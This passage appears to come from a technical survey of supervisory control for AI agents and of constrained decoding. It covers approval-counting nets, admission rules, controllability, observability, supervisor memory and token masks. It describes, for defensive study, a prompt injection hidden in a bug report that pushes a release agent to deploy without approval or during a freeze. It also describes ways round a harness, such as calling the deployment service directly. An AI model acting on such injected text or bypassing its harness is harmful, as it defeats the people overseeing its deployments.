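M = M₀ + (approvals given) − (deployments) ≥ 0

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, so the net enforces the earlier rule that deployments may never outnumber approvals. The builder can establish this without examining any states. If a deployment instead checked for the mark and left it in place, as ordinary software does with an "approved" flag, one approval would authorise any number of deployments, and an attacker could replay an old approval.

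Marks can also carry data. In Gu and Zhu's design, an approval carries a digest, a short code computed from the exact files that the human approved. The deployment has to match this digest, so an agent cannot get approval for one version and deploy another. The email and payments assistant could enforce its transfer cap in a similar way, by starting each day with c marks for each recipient and using v of them for each transfer of v.

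Places of this kind enforce any limit on weighted counts of events, as long as the supervisor can block every action that uses up marks. They do not guarantee that the task can finish, because a budget may run out first. They are also not enough for a condition that an outside event can cancel, such as the absence of a freeze. For such conditions, Gu and Zhu use the alternating removal described above, with markings in place of states. They call the set that remains K↑, and the supervisor permits a controllable transition exactly when it leads to a marking in K↑. The calculation takes time at most proportional to the number of transitions times the square of the number of reachable markings, which must be finite.

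### The admission rule

The harness executes a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. An interface can translate the model's text into a transition of the net.
2. A validator accepts the call's arguments, for example because the recipient is on an approved list.
3. The current marking contains the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor permits the transition.

The third and fourth checks stop different attacks. Suppose text hidden in a bug report persuades the agent to deploy immediately, without an approval. The call fails the third check, however the attack is worded. If the hidden text instead persuades the agent to publish a fully approved release during a freeze, the call passes the third check, because the net includes that transition as physically possible, but fails the fourth, because it leads to a forbidden marking.

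Gu and Zhu tested the third check in a simulation, with a script in place of the model. At each step the script proposed an unapproved deployment with a probability that they varied from 0 to 0.5, and it sometimes made a legitimate call too early. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. The harness allowed no unauthorised deployments. For comparison, they simulated a classifier that missed 10% or 30% of injected proposals. Even with no attacks, about 15% of its episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script sometimes deployed too early and the classifier checked only for injected instructions. Because the proposals were scripted, the simulation shows how each design handles a bad proposal but not how often a real model makes one.

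The full release agent has 20 places and 18 transitions. Gu and Zhu used it to show how much the computed supervisor depends on labelling events correctly. In one version, the rollout goes live by itself, and the model includes both an abort and a thaw. When they assumed that the supervisor could stop a rollout from completing, the algorithm produced a supervisor that permits deployment. When they correctly labelled completion as uncontrollable, the resulting supervisor never allowed a rollout to start.

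Even that supervisor depended on falsely labelling human approval as controllable. It prevented humans from giving approval so that the system would not get stuck with an approval that nobody could use. When Gu and Zhu also labelled human reviews and test verdicts as uncontrollable, no safe nonblocking supervisor existed. With a separate publishing step, deployment was possible under either labelling, and 30 of the 32 reachable markings remained. The algorithm cannot check the labels, so if a builder labels an event as controllable when it is not, the proof will not apply to the real system.

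### Carrying the proof over to the running system

Gu and Zhu's transfer theorem extends the guarantee from the net to the running system if the four assumptions listed earlier for the email assistant hold. The theorem depends on a correspondence between markings and the real situations they describe, including all the files, messages and credentials in those situations. The table restates the assumptions in terms of markings and gives examples of failures from the release agent.

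| Assumption | A failure | How a builder can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The initial marking describes the real starting situation | The net starts with an approval that no human gave | Check the initial marking when writing the net |
| Each executed call or reported event changes the marking in the way it changes the system | The interface records the deletion of the production database as the deletion of a test copy | Test the interface; handle calls and events one at a time |
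| Every marking that is not forbidden describes only safe situations | The forbidden markings leave out leaked credentials | Include every fact on which safety depends |
| Every consequential action passes the admission rule, and every outside event reaches the harness | The agent calls the deployment service from a command line, or nobody reports an incident | Confine the agent and keep credentials away from it; have each source report its events over an authenticated channel |

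The proof follows the system step by step. The correspondence holds at the start by the first assumption. The fourth assumption limits every later step to an admitted call, a reported event or an internal step that affects nothing outside, such as drafting text. The second ensures that each of these steps preserves the correspondence. The supervisor keeps the marking out of the forbidden set, so the real situation is safe by the third assumption.

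Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error in practice. The second assumption also requires an admitted call to take effect together with the change in the marking, with no outside event in between. In the rollout example, an incident could occur after the supervisor has approved "confirm" but before the release goes live. The release would then go live during a freeze, even though every check was correct.

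This assumption is also harder to meet when a system relies on a language model to interpret events. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield for agents that uses a written manual and the list of tools to work out in advance which calls are unsafe in each situation and which make progress towards finishing the task. It blocks unsafe calls. When a safe call makes no progress, it allows the call and suggests one that would. But tasks and some tool outputs are in ordinary language, so a second language model has to translate them into formal events. If the translation is wrong, the shield applies its precomputed decisions to the wrong situation.

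Confining the agent does not ensure that outside events reach the harness. The harness receives the result of any call it executed itself, and the builder can arrange for human approvals to take effect only through the harness, but reports of incidents have to come from another source. If a reported event does not fit the current marking, the harness stops admitting calls and alerts a human, but it cannot respond this way to an event that nobody reports. Gu and Zhu suggest querying the source of the freeze before admitting a release.

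### When the plant is unknown

Nobody can list everything a language model might do, but the builder doesn't need to list the model's proposals because the supervisor can block any of them. The builder must still state what the tools, the users and the outside world might do next, because the supervisor can't block these uncontrollable events.

Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, study the case in which the builder has only data. The data consist of sequences that someone has observed, a note of which ones completed the task, and a set D⁻ of sequences known to be impossible. K is now the set of observed, completed sequences that the policy allows. Liu and colleagues prove that a single nonblocking supervisor can enforce a nonempty K on every plant consistent with the data if and only if, for every s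 in K̄ and every uncontrollable event u,

su ∈ K̄ ∪ D⁻

Unlike the original condition, this one does not mention L. Any uncontrollable event counts as possible after any sequence unless the builder knows that it is not, because the supervisor has to work for every plant consistent with the data, including the one that can produce everything except the sequences in D⁻.

In the paper's example, a robot has six possible moves, one of which, d, is an uncontrollable drift. The robot has reached its goal by the routes acb and bcf, and the policy allows both. The data fail the test for two reasons. They include the sequence acd, so drift can take the robot off the first route. They also neither show that ad can happen nor rule it out, so the supervisor has to allow for a drift straight after a. More observations would not necessarily help, because each new route in K brings more possible drifts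 to account for, and observation alone can't show that a sequence is impossible.

The rollout example shows how much this caution can restrict the agent. If the builder knows nothing about the deployment service, a version might go live without anyone having started a rollout. "Incident" followed by "go live" is then possible from the beginning, and the supervisor can't block either event, so no supervisor can enforce the policy. If the builder knows that nothing goes live without a "start", a supervisor can enforce the policy, but only by never allowing "start". If the builder also knows that the service waits for "confirm", the agent can deploy.

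In general, overestimating what the plant can do keeps the supervisor safe but makes it less permissive. If K is controllable for a plant that can produce more than the real one, then the part of K that the real plant can produce is controllable for the real plant, because the real plant has fewer uncontrollable events that could lead outside K. Underestimating the plant can make the supervisor unsafe, because a single uncontrollable event that the builder left out may lead to a violation.

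If the plant model overestimates what the real plant can do, the guarantee that the system can finish no longer holds, because the only route to the end may consist of events that the real plant cannot produce. Liu and colleagues therefore need to know which observed sequences completed the task. When they left this information out of the robot example, the supervisor was safe but allowed the robot into a dead end. Observed completions are weaker evidence with a language model than with a machine, because the model may never propose the call that would finish a task, even if the supervisor allows it.

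### When every event can be blocked

Reniers and Cai note that if there are no uncontrollable events, K̄Σᵤ is empty and every specification is controllable. This is nearly the case for a supervisor that masks tokens, since only the prompt and a length limit are beyond its control.

The assistant's transfer cap and revocation rule also pass the test. Many uncontrollable events occur around the assistant, but only its own transfers and messages can break these rules.

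Removing dead ends is also simpler when the supervisor can block everything. Deleting a state never makes another state unsafe, so one pass is enough. But the builder still has to determine which partial outputs can be completed, which may be difficult for text.

The supervisor must still meet the second condition in Ray's theorem, which is that it can recognise whether the sequence so far is free of violations. This can require more memory than a small supervisor has or, as with personal data, a judgement of meaning. Being able to block every token doesn't make either problem easier.

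## Fitting the supervisor into limited memory and information

A supervisor uses its current state to decide what to block, so it makes the same decisions after any two histories that leave it in the same state. If the policy requires different decisions after those histories, the supervisor needs enough memory to distinguish them.

### Histories the supervisor must tell apart

For a given policy, two histories s and t are equivalent if, for every continuation u, the sequence su complies exactly when tu does. Suppose s and t are not equivalent, so that some u is allowed after s but forbidden after t. A supervisor that is in the same state after both histories makes the same decisions throughout u. It either lets all of u through in both cases, which violates the policy after t, or blocks part of u in both cases, even though u is allowed after s.

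If the plant can produce any event at any time, an exact supervisor therefore needs a separate state for each class of equivalent compliant histories. One state per class is also enough, because the class of a history and the next event determine the class of the longer history. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory, applied to supervisors. The assistant's revocation policy has two classes, before and after the user revokes access, so one bit is enough.

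Gu and Zhu apply this argument to the earlier rule that deployments may never outnumber approvals, which has a separate class for every number of unused approvals. The supervisor therefore needs a counter with no upper limit. The counter grows by only one bit each time its range doubles, so 20 bits are enough for a million unused approvals. If the builder has to fix the size, the counter can stop at its maximum and ignore further approvals until a deployment uses one up. The stored number is then never higher than the true one, so the rule still holds, but the supervisor may refuse deployments that a human has approved. For example, a one-bit counter ignores a second approval that arrives before the first is used.

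### The transfer cap in states and in bits

Suppose the assistant may transfer at most 1,000 euros a day to each of 100 recipients, in whole euros. Each recipient's total is one of 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so there are 1001¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰⁰. A flat automaton has one state for each combination, and no two of these states can be merged. If a recipient has received a euros in one history and a larger amount b in another, a further transfer of 1,000 − a is allowed after the first history but not after the second.

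But the supervisor can store the same information in 100 ten-bit counters, since ten bits can represent 1,024 values. Together the counters take 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

The number of states matters when the builder computes every decision in advance and stores it in a table, as Gu and Zhu do. They warn that the number can grow exponentially when marks carry data such as names or amounts. A table for the transfer cap would be impossible to write down, but it is also unnecessary, because comparing one total with the cap gives the right answer for every combination.

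The figure of 1,000 bits assumes a fixed, numbered list of recipients. Ray allows any number of recipients and stores each one's total in a dictionary. Lookup time grows only logarithmically with the number of entries, but storage grows linearly and includes the recipients' names. A name such as an international account number can have 34 characters, or 272 bits at eight bits per character, so the names may take far more space than the totals. Ray also treats each combination of recipient and day as a new entry, so no total has to be reset. If the trusted clock never runs backwards, the supervisor can delete the previous day's entries.

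### Trading memory for strictness

A builder with less memory can store a rounded total. Let r be the stored total for a recipient, starting at 0 each day. The supervisor allows a transfer of v euros if r + v ≤ 1,000, and then replaces r with r + v rounded up to the next hundred. Each stored total has 11 possible values and fits into four bits, so 100 recipients need 400 bits.

The cap still holds because the stored total r is never lower than the true total. Both start at 0, each transfer adds v to both, and rounding up can only increase r. So if r + v is at most 1,000, the true total after the transfer is also at most 1,000.

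The drawback is that small transfers use up the cap quickly. Each one-euro transfer adds 100 to the stored total, so after ten of them the total is 1,000 and the recipient, who has received ten euros, can receive nothing more that day. Anyone who could trick the assistant into making those ten transfers could stop further payments to that recipient until midnight. A single transfer of 1,000 euros still goes through. Each transfer adds at most 99 euros of rounding, so the supervisor never blocks a day's nth transfer to a recipient if it brings the true total to no more than 1,000 − 99(n − 1) euros, which is 802 euros for the third transfer.

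Rounding down would be unsafe. The supervisor would record a transfer of 99 euros as zero, and the assistant could repeat it without limit.

Rounding is only one way to save memory. All the designs below enforce the cap, but they block different transfers.

| What the supervisor stores | Bits | What it blocks unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| An exact total for each recipient | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Each total rounded up to the next hundred | 400 | Some transfers that follow smaller ones |
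| Whether each recipient has been paid today | 100 | Every second payment to the same recipient |
| Ten exact totals, each shared by ten recipients | 100 | Transfers to people whose group has used up its 1,000 euros |
| One exact total for everyone | 10 | All transfers beyond 1,000 euros a day |

The third and fourth designs use the same amount of memory, so the choice between them depends on how the user pays people. Shared totals also work when nobody can list the recipients in advance, because a fixed formula can assign any new name to one of the ten groups.

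Every design except the first saves memory by using one state for histories that the policy treats differently. This is safe if the state permits only events that the policy allows after every history leading to that state.

### Shrinking a supervisor without making it stricter

A builder can sometimes reduce the supervisor's memory without making it block more. The algorithm for the most permissive supervisor runs the plant and the specification together. Su and Wonham (2004) point out in *Supervisor Reduction for Discrete-Event Systems* that the resulting supervisor typically has about as many states as the product of the two. Much of this information is redundant because the supervisor tracks constraints that the plant already enforces.

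Two states of a supervisor are compatible if neither permits an event that the other has to block and they do not conflict over which runs count as finished. The supervisor's decision about an event makes no difference in states where the plant cannot produce that event. A builder can merge a group of compatible states if any given event leads from all of them into the same group.

Su and Wonham, in *A Generalized Theory on Supervisor Reduction*, illustrate this with a water tank that fills at a constant rate and has a valve at the bottom. The supervisor has to keep the water from becoming extremely high, and the version they first compute has four states. Merging three of them leaves a two-state supervisor that forbids closing the valve while the water is high, which a designer can easily check. *Supervisor Design for Minimal Event Observation in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) cites larger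 reductions by a 1986 algorithm from Vaz and Wonham, which cut one supervisor from 32 states to 2 and another from 24 to 4.

Finding the smallest possible supervisor is hard because two states that can each merge with a third cannot always merge with each other. Suppose the supervisor permits an event in state A and must block it in state C, while the plant cannot produce it in state B. Then B can merge with either A or C, but not both, and the builder's choice affects which other states can merge.

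*On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that deciding whether a supervisor with a given number of states exists is as hard as deciding whether a graph can be coloured with a given number of colours so that no two connected points share a colour. In the proof, each point becomes a plant state. If two points are connected, the same event can occur in both of their states, and the supervisor must then block a different event depending on which state the plant was in. It therefore needs different states for connected points but can use the same state for points that are not connected. A graph with n points can be coloured with k colours exactly when a supervisor with n + k states exists.

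Graph colouring is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check, but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. Su and Wonham also proved that finding a smallest supervisor is NP-hard. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm that often makes a supervisor much smaller but does not guarantee the minimum. A lower bound they computed on the size showed that the algorithm had reached the minimum in many cases.

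This difficulty arises only at the design stage and has little effect on memory at run time. A supervisor with twice as many states as necessary makes the same decisions and needs one extra bit to store its current state. The extra states matter more if the supervisor is stored as a lookup table, which doubles in length, or if a person wants to check what it does.

### Plants made of many parts

The algorithms for testing controllability and computing a supervisor take time polynomial in the number of plant states, but a builder rarely starts with a list of those states. An agent's environment consists of separate tools and services, whose state counts multiply, as with the ten machines described earlier.

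In *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) studied plants described as a list of small machines that share events. They proved that deciding whether a supervisor can make such a plant behave exactly as specified is PSPACE-complete, even if the specification is a single machine and the supervisor observes every event. A computer can solve the problem with modest memory, because it only needs to store one current state per machine as it searches, but every known method can take exponential time.

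Checking a finished supervisor against a plant of many parts is also PSPACE-complete. The problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of machines has a fixed limit. The number of policies needs no such limit if the plant and the supervisor are each a single machine, because the builder can check each policy separately and the total time stays polynomial.

Rohloff and Lafortune show that calculating each decision only when an event comes up does not avoid the work in general, because deciding whether one event is safe to permit at the beginning is already PSPACE-complete. In their proof, everything after that event is uncontrollable, so the supervisor can permit it only if no possible sequence afterwards leads to a violation. The agent also has to wait for any calculation left until run time.

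The transfer cap is easy to enforce despite its hundred counters. Every violation ends with a transfer that the supervisor can still block, so it only has to check the next step. Enforcement is hard in cases like the software rollout, where permitting one event starts a chain that the supervisor cannot stop.

### When the supervisor misses events

So far, the supervisor has observed every event and discarded information only to save memory. If it misses an event, it has to treat some different histories the same way, no matter how much memory it has.

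Suppose the user can revoke the assistant's access on a website that does not report to the supervisor. The supervisor then can't distinguish a history in which nothing has happened from one in which the user has revoked access. The policy allows an email after the first history but forbids it after the second, so a safe supervisor has to block the email in both cases. Since the user could revoke access at any time, the supervisor has to block every email and transfer from the start, even for users who never revoke access.

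Hiding the bank's replies from the supervisor does less damage. Suppose only completed transfers count towards the cap, and the bank sometimes rejects one. A supervisor that sees the replies can leave rejected transfers out of the total. Without the replies, it has to count every transfer it has allowed. If the bank rejects a transfer of 600 euros and the assistant tries again, the supervisor blocks the second attempt, because the first might have gone through.

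Lin and Wonham gave the general condition, which *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* restates. Let P(s) be the part of a history s that the supervisor observes. With L again the plant's sequences and K̄ the beginnings of allowed sequences, K is observable if, for all s and t in K̄ with P(s) = P(t) and every controllable event e,

if se ∈ K̄ and te ∈ L, then te ∈ K̄.

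In other words, if an event is allowed after one history, it must not be forbidden after another that looks the same to the supervisor. The condition fails in the hidden revocation example, where s is the empty history, t is "revoke" and e is "send". Exact enforcement requires both this condition and controllability.

If the condition fails, the builder has to accept a stricter policy, and there may be no single best one. Suppose the supervisor can switch a file-reading tool on or off but can't detect when the assistant uses it, and the policy forbids sending email after reading a file. The supervisor can leave the tool off and allow email, or leave it on and block all email. Both choices are safe, and neither can permit more and stay safe. But permitting everything that either choice permits would let the assistant read a file and then send an email. The earlier argument for a unique most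 permissive supervisor fails here because it relied on combining solutions this way.

One remedy is to require normality, a stronger property under which the visible events alone determine whether a possible history complies. Every specification has a largest normal part, but *Supervisor Design for Minimal Event Observation in Discrete Event Systems* notes that this part is often too conservative. In the file example, a history with a hidden reading looks the same as one without it, so normality rules out switching the tool off and leaves blocking all email as the only solution. A later condition, relative observability, is less strict than normality and still guarantees a largest solution.

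The more direct remedy is to make the missing event visible, for instance by having the supervisor check with the website that access is still valid before each email. Every such connection costs money to build and maintain, so the 2026 paper also gives a method for choosing the smallest set of events a supervisor needs to observe to make the same decisions as before. It treats the choice as an optimisation problem in which the selected events must distinguish every history that requires a block from those that require permission. For the transfer cap, the supervisor needs to see transfers and the date but not emails.

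### What missing events cost in memory and computation

Tsitsiklis found a polynomial-time test for whether a supervisor that misses some events can still produce exactly the specified behaviour. The test searches for two histories that look the same to the supervisor and an event that is allowed after one but forbidden after the other. It follows both histories at once and records only the current states of the plant and the specification, so the number of combinations stays polynomial.

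The supervisor may still need exponentially many states. In Tsitsiklis's example, a hidden first event selects one of n positions and a value, 0 or 1. The plant then produces n visible digits, with the selected value in the selected position, and reveals the position only afterwards. The supervisor must block one of two events, depending on the value. If it had seen the first event, it could have stored the value alone. Since it did not, it has to store every digit, because any of them might be the selected one. The plant has roughly n² states, but the supervisor needs at least 2ⁿ.

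As with the transfer cap, this is a problem for a supervisor stored as a table but not for one written as a program. With n = 100, the program has to store 100 bits. More generally, the supervisor can store one bit for each combination of plant and specification states, recording whether that combination fits what it has observed, and update the bits after every visible event. This moves the work from design to run time, where each update takes polynomial time if the plant is a single machine of manageable size.

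Exact behaviour is also an unusually easy target. A builder is more likely to want a supervisor that permits at least certain tasks and stays within certain limits. Tsitsiklis proved that when some events are hidden, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a supervisor exists unless P = NP. If the only requirement is that the system always has a possible next event, the problem is PSPACE-hard. Looser requirements are harder because they don't settle every decision in advance, as an exact target does, so the builder has to search through combinations of decisions that affect each other.

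### Rules that software can analyse in advance

Builders usually write policies in a special-purpose language and want a program to check them for mistakes before use. A basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything, since a rule with contradictory conditions gives no protection. Ray shows that whether this check is possible depends on which counter operations the language allows.

If rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero, no algorithm can perform the check for every policy. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray's proof turns a program into a policy in which each clock tick carries out one instruction, and a violation occurs when, and only when, the program halts. No algorithm can decide for all programs whether they halt. Enforcing the policy is still easy, because the supervisor carries out only one instruction per tick,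 but the builder can't always find out beforehand whether the supervisor will ever block anything.

Ray also describes a more limited language in which the check is in PSPACE. Its counters only go up. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number but not with another counter. A rule about individual recipients may use only the records of the recipient named in the current action.

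Two simplifications make the analysis possible. First, if a rule never compares a counter with anything above 1,000, all values above 1,000 have the same effect, so the analysis can treat them as one value, leaving 1,002 in total. Second, if some sequence of transfers breaks the cap for one recipient, the transfers to that recipient alone also break it, so checking one recipient is enough, however many there are. This reduces the 1001¹⁰⁰ combinations to 1,002. The check can still take time exponential in the length of the policy, because a cap of a billion takes only ten digits to write but gives the counter a billion values.

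The limited language can express the transfer cap, the revocation policy, daily call limits and rules that require a login before access. Daily limits fit because each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to be reset. The rule that deployments may never outnumber approvals does not fit, because it needs either a counter that goes down or a comparison between two counters. Allowing such comparisons in general would make the check impossible again, since the difference between two rising counters can go up and down. A builder who wants to keep the check can give each approval its own identifier. The rule then becomes a cap of one deployment per identifier and a requirement, like the login rule, that the approval come first.

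## Enforcing the form of text by masking tokens

A supervisor that masks tokens can block almost every event, so its main task is to check, before each token, whether the text could still end up complying. A small automaton can do this exactly for rules about form, such as "the output is a date" or "the output is JSON with these fields". Developers call this method constrained decoding and mostly use it so that other software can read the model's output.

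### From a pattern to a token mask

The developer starts with a pattern or a JSON schema, which lists the fields an object must have and the type of each value. Software turns it into a finite-state machine that reads one character at a time. The text may end only in certain states, called accepting states.

The model writes tokens, however, and a token can hold several symbols of the format or only part of one. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this mismatch as the main source of complexity in such systems. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, deal with it before the model writes anything. For every state and every token, they run the token's characters through the machine. If the machine can read them all, the token goes on that state's list of permitted tokens. The supervisor then repeats four steps:

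1. Look up the permitted tokens for the current state.
2. Set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to one.
3. Sample a token.
4. Move to the state that the token leads to.

The special token that ends the text is permitted only in accepting states.

Willard and Louf give an example with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the model picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" can extend it. If the model picks "1" instead, the mask again removes only "A".

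Looking up a state's list of allowed tokens takes the same time on average however large the vocabulary is, but storing the lists takes memory. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) calculates that for a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, the lists take 77 megabytes for a schema with 104 states and 1.5 gigabytes for one with 1,970 states. Asadulaev's system stores only the automaton, which takes one megabyte for the larger schema, and recomputes the current state's list at every step. On a laptop's graphics processor, recomputing the list takes 7 to 18 microseconds, while running the model takes 7 to 15 milliseconds.

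### Formats with nesting

JSON objects and lists can be nested inside each other to any depth, and their brackets must be closed by matching brackets in reverse order. By the argument about equivalent histories, an exact supervisor needs a different state for each sequence of unclosed brackets. There are infinitely many such sequences, so no finite-state machine is enough. The supervisor needs a stack, which here is a list of the unclosed brackets. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last one when the matching closing bracket arrives.

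No table can cover every possible stack. *XGrammar* (2024) describes a widely used engine that solves this problem by dividing the vocabulary. For most tokens, the top of the stack determines whether they are permitted, so the engine computes the answer in advance. It checks the few remaining tokens against the rest of the stack as the model writes. In Asadulaev's tests on schemas that refer to themselves, only 7 to 12 tokens in the vocabulary needed this check.

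Some systems simplify the format instead. Asadulaev's engine limits the stack to 64 entries, so it blocks valid JSON that is nested more deeply. A library that Asadulaev built on writes out three levels of nesting and then silently drops the field that would contain the fourth, so its guarantee applies to a different schema from the one the developer wrote.

Agents complicate masking further because one answer can mix prose with calls to several tools, each with its own format. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the successor to XGrammar, lets the model write freely until it produces the marker that opens a call to a particular tool. The engine then applies the mask for that tool's arguments and lifts it when the call is complete.

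### Dead ends and length limits

A mask must also be nonblocking, which means that the model can always finish a valid text. Suppose a field may have at most six characters and must end in ".com". The text "abc" is within the limit, but only three more characters fit and the ending needs four. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls such a state dead, because no path leads from it to an accepting state, and permits only tokens that lead to live states. The builder can remove all dead states in one pass before the model starts.

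The vocabulary itself can create dead ends. If the only valid next character is one that no token begins with, the mask removes every token. A vocabulary with a token for every byte avoids this. A limit on nesting can also leave no permitted token, in which case Asadulaev's engine stops with an error instead of returning invalid text.

The supervisor cannot block the cut-off at a length limit, but it can count the remaining tokens as part of its state and forbid any state in which the tokens have run out and the text is incomplete. Working backwards from these states gives a simple rule. In its basic form, let need(q) be the smallest number of tokens that can complete the text from state q:

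need(q) = 0 if q is accepting, and otherwise the minimum of 1 + need(q′) over all states q′ that one permitted token can reach

With r tokens left, the supervisor permits a token leading to q′ only if 1 + need(q′) ≤ r. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) gives an example in which valid text consists of matched brackets followed by an "x", and the limit is three tokens. After "(", two tokens remain. A second "(" would use one of them and require three more for "))x", so the supervisor removes it, and the model can write only "()x".

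Asadulaev proves that for finite-state formats this rule makes every output valid under any limit that a valid output can meet, and that any less restrictive mask would lose this guarantee. The rule is therefore the maximally permissive supervisor for this problem. In tests, all 90 JSON outputs were valid with the rule and 3 of 90 without it. For self-referring schemas, 54 of 61 outputs were valid with the rule and 2 of 61 without it. *TruncProof* (2026) enforces a similar condition for JSON grammars.

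The rule preserves the form by cutting content. In one of Asadulaev's tests, the model had to give the details of a conference. With 320 tokens, the output listed three attendees. With 48, it listed one attendee, named "Dr.", and with 32 it left the venue and city blank and listed nobody. All three outputs follow the schema, and software could process the last one as a conference with no attendees.

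### How masking distorts the model's choices

A maximally permissive mask never rules out a valid text, but it can greatly change how often the model produces each one. Suppose the model's first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Without the mask, the model completes the text validly 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid completion | Probability of this token and a valid completion | Share with masking | Share among the model's own valid texts |
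|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask permits both, and the model picks A 90% of the time. The mask then forces it into a continuation that it would otherwise have chosen 1% of the time. If we instead let the model write freely and kept only the valid texts, about 9% of them would start with A (0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09)).

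In general, let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step t. Rescaling divides the chosen token's probability by Zₜ, so under masking a valid text x of t tokens has the probability

P(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₜ)

Conditioning on validity also divides P(x), but by the same number for every valid text: the probability that the model writes a valid text, which is 0.099 in the example. If one further token completes the text, masking divides by 0.01 after A and by 0.9 after B. Masking therefore favours the texts that the model was most likely to stray from. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and a rule that a string starting with 0 may contain only zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

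Grammar-aligned decoding methods aim at the conditional distribution. To reach it exactly, the supervisor would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely, would complete the text validly after that token. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, note that exact sampling of this kind is intractable because that chance depends on every possible continuation. The supervisor could instead let the model write whole answers and discard the invalid ones. This takes about ten attempts per valid answer in the example, but would take about a million if only one answer in a million were valid.

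Practical methods estimate the missing factor. One of them, ASAp, starts by treating every permitted token as certain to lead to a valid text and lowers its estimates as it samples, so it has to generate many answers to the same prompt before the distribution improves. *AdapTrack* (2025) presents a variant that revises earlier choices within an answer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) allows some distortion in return for much less computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model, rewarding it for good complete outputs while the mask is on. These methods affect how good the valid text is, while the guarantee of form holds however distorted the distribution is.

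### Validity and speed in practice

Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% when Lee and colleagues asked six models whose weights anyone can download for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The guarantee depends on how well the system translates the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) ran six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 schemas from real use and found gaps in the schema features the systems supported.

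The delay depends heavily on the software and the format. XGrammar prepares its tables before the model starts, which suits a fixed format but not an agent whose set of tools changes with every request. On tool-calling formats, Li and colleagues measured more than a second of preparation for XGrammar and about 10 milliseconds for XGrammar-2, which builds most of its tables only when it needs them. Answers with XGrammar-2 took at most 6% longer than answers without a mask. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that a JSON mask slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 in vLLM, a common program for running models.

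Other measurements are less favourable. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that, with small models, constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on one set of mathematics problems, although no method was slower than the plain prompt on a second set. Averages can also obscure long pauses. *GRID* (2026) reports that, on a grammar for SQL, a database language, XGrammar typically computed a mask in 72 microseconds but took more than 25 milliseconds for each of the slowest 1%.

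A mask can even save time, because when only one continuation is valid, the supervisor can write it without running the model. For example, after a person's name, a schema may allow only the label of the next field. In Asadulaev's tests, 31% of the tokens were of this kind, so the model ran 0.69 times per token of JSON, compared with about once per token of free text. The supervisor has to divide such text into tokens in the usual way, because the model learned from text divided that way. When an earlier version divided it differently, the model once wrote "Just-Luc Moreau" instead of "Jean-Luc".

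### Does a required format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format restrictions, and constrained decoding in particular, can make models worse at reasoning, although they help with classification. *CRANE* (2025) argued on theoretical grounds that reasoning suffers because a grammar that admits only the final answer keeps the model from writing the intermediate steps it uses to reach that answer. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the loss comes from the mask and how much from asking for the format.

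Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same prompts with and without a mask. On mathematics, science and logic questions, asking for a format lowered the open-weight models' scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered them by a further 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, the effect was already present without the mask. Three recent commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra.

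Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that the mask itself does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. In their proof, the formula above gives the correct answer y a masked probability of P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₜ), which is at least P(y) because no Zₜ is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the mask permits the correct answer, that there are no dead ends and that the reasoning before the answer is the same with and without the mask. In tests on open-weight models, masked answers were consistently at least as accurate as unmasked ones. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the mask also used facts about the task, for example that the answer has exactly four letters.

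Part of the disagreement comes from how answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so masking can turn errors into successes only by fixing the format. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from malformed output, so masking can improve the score less.

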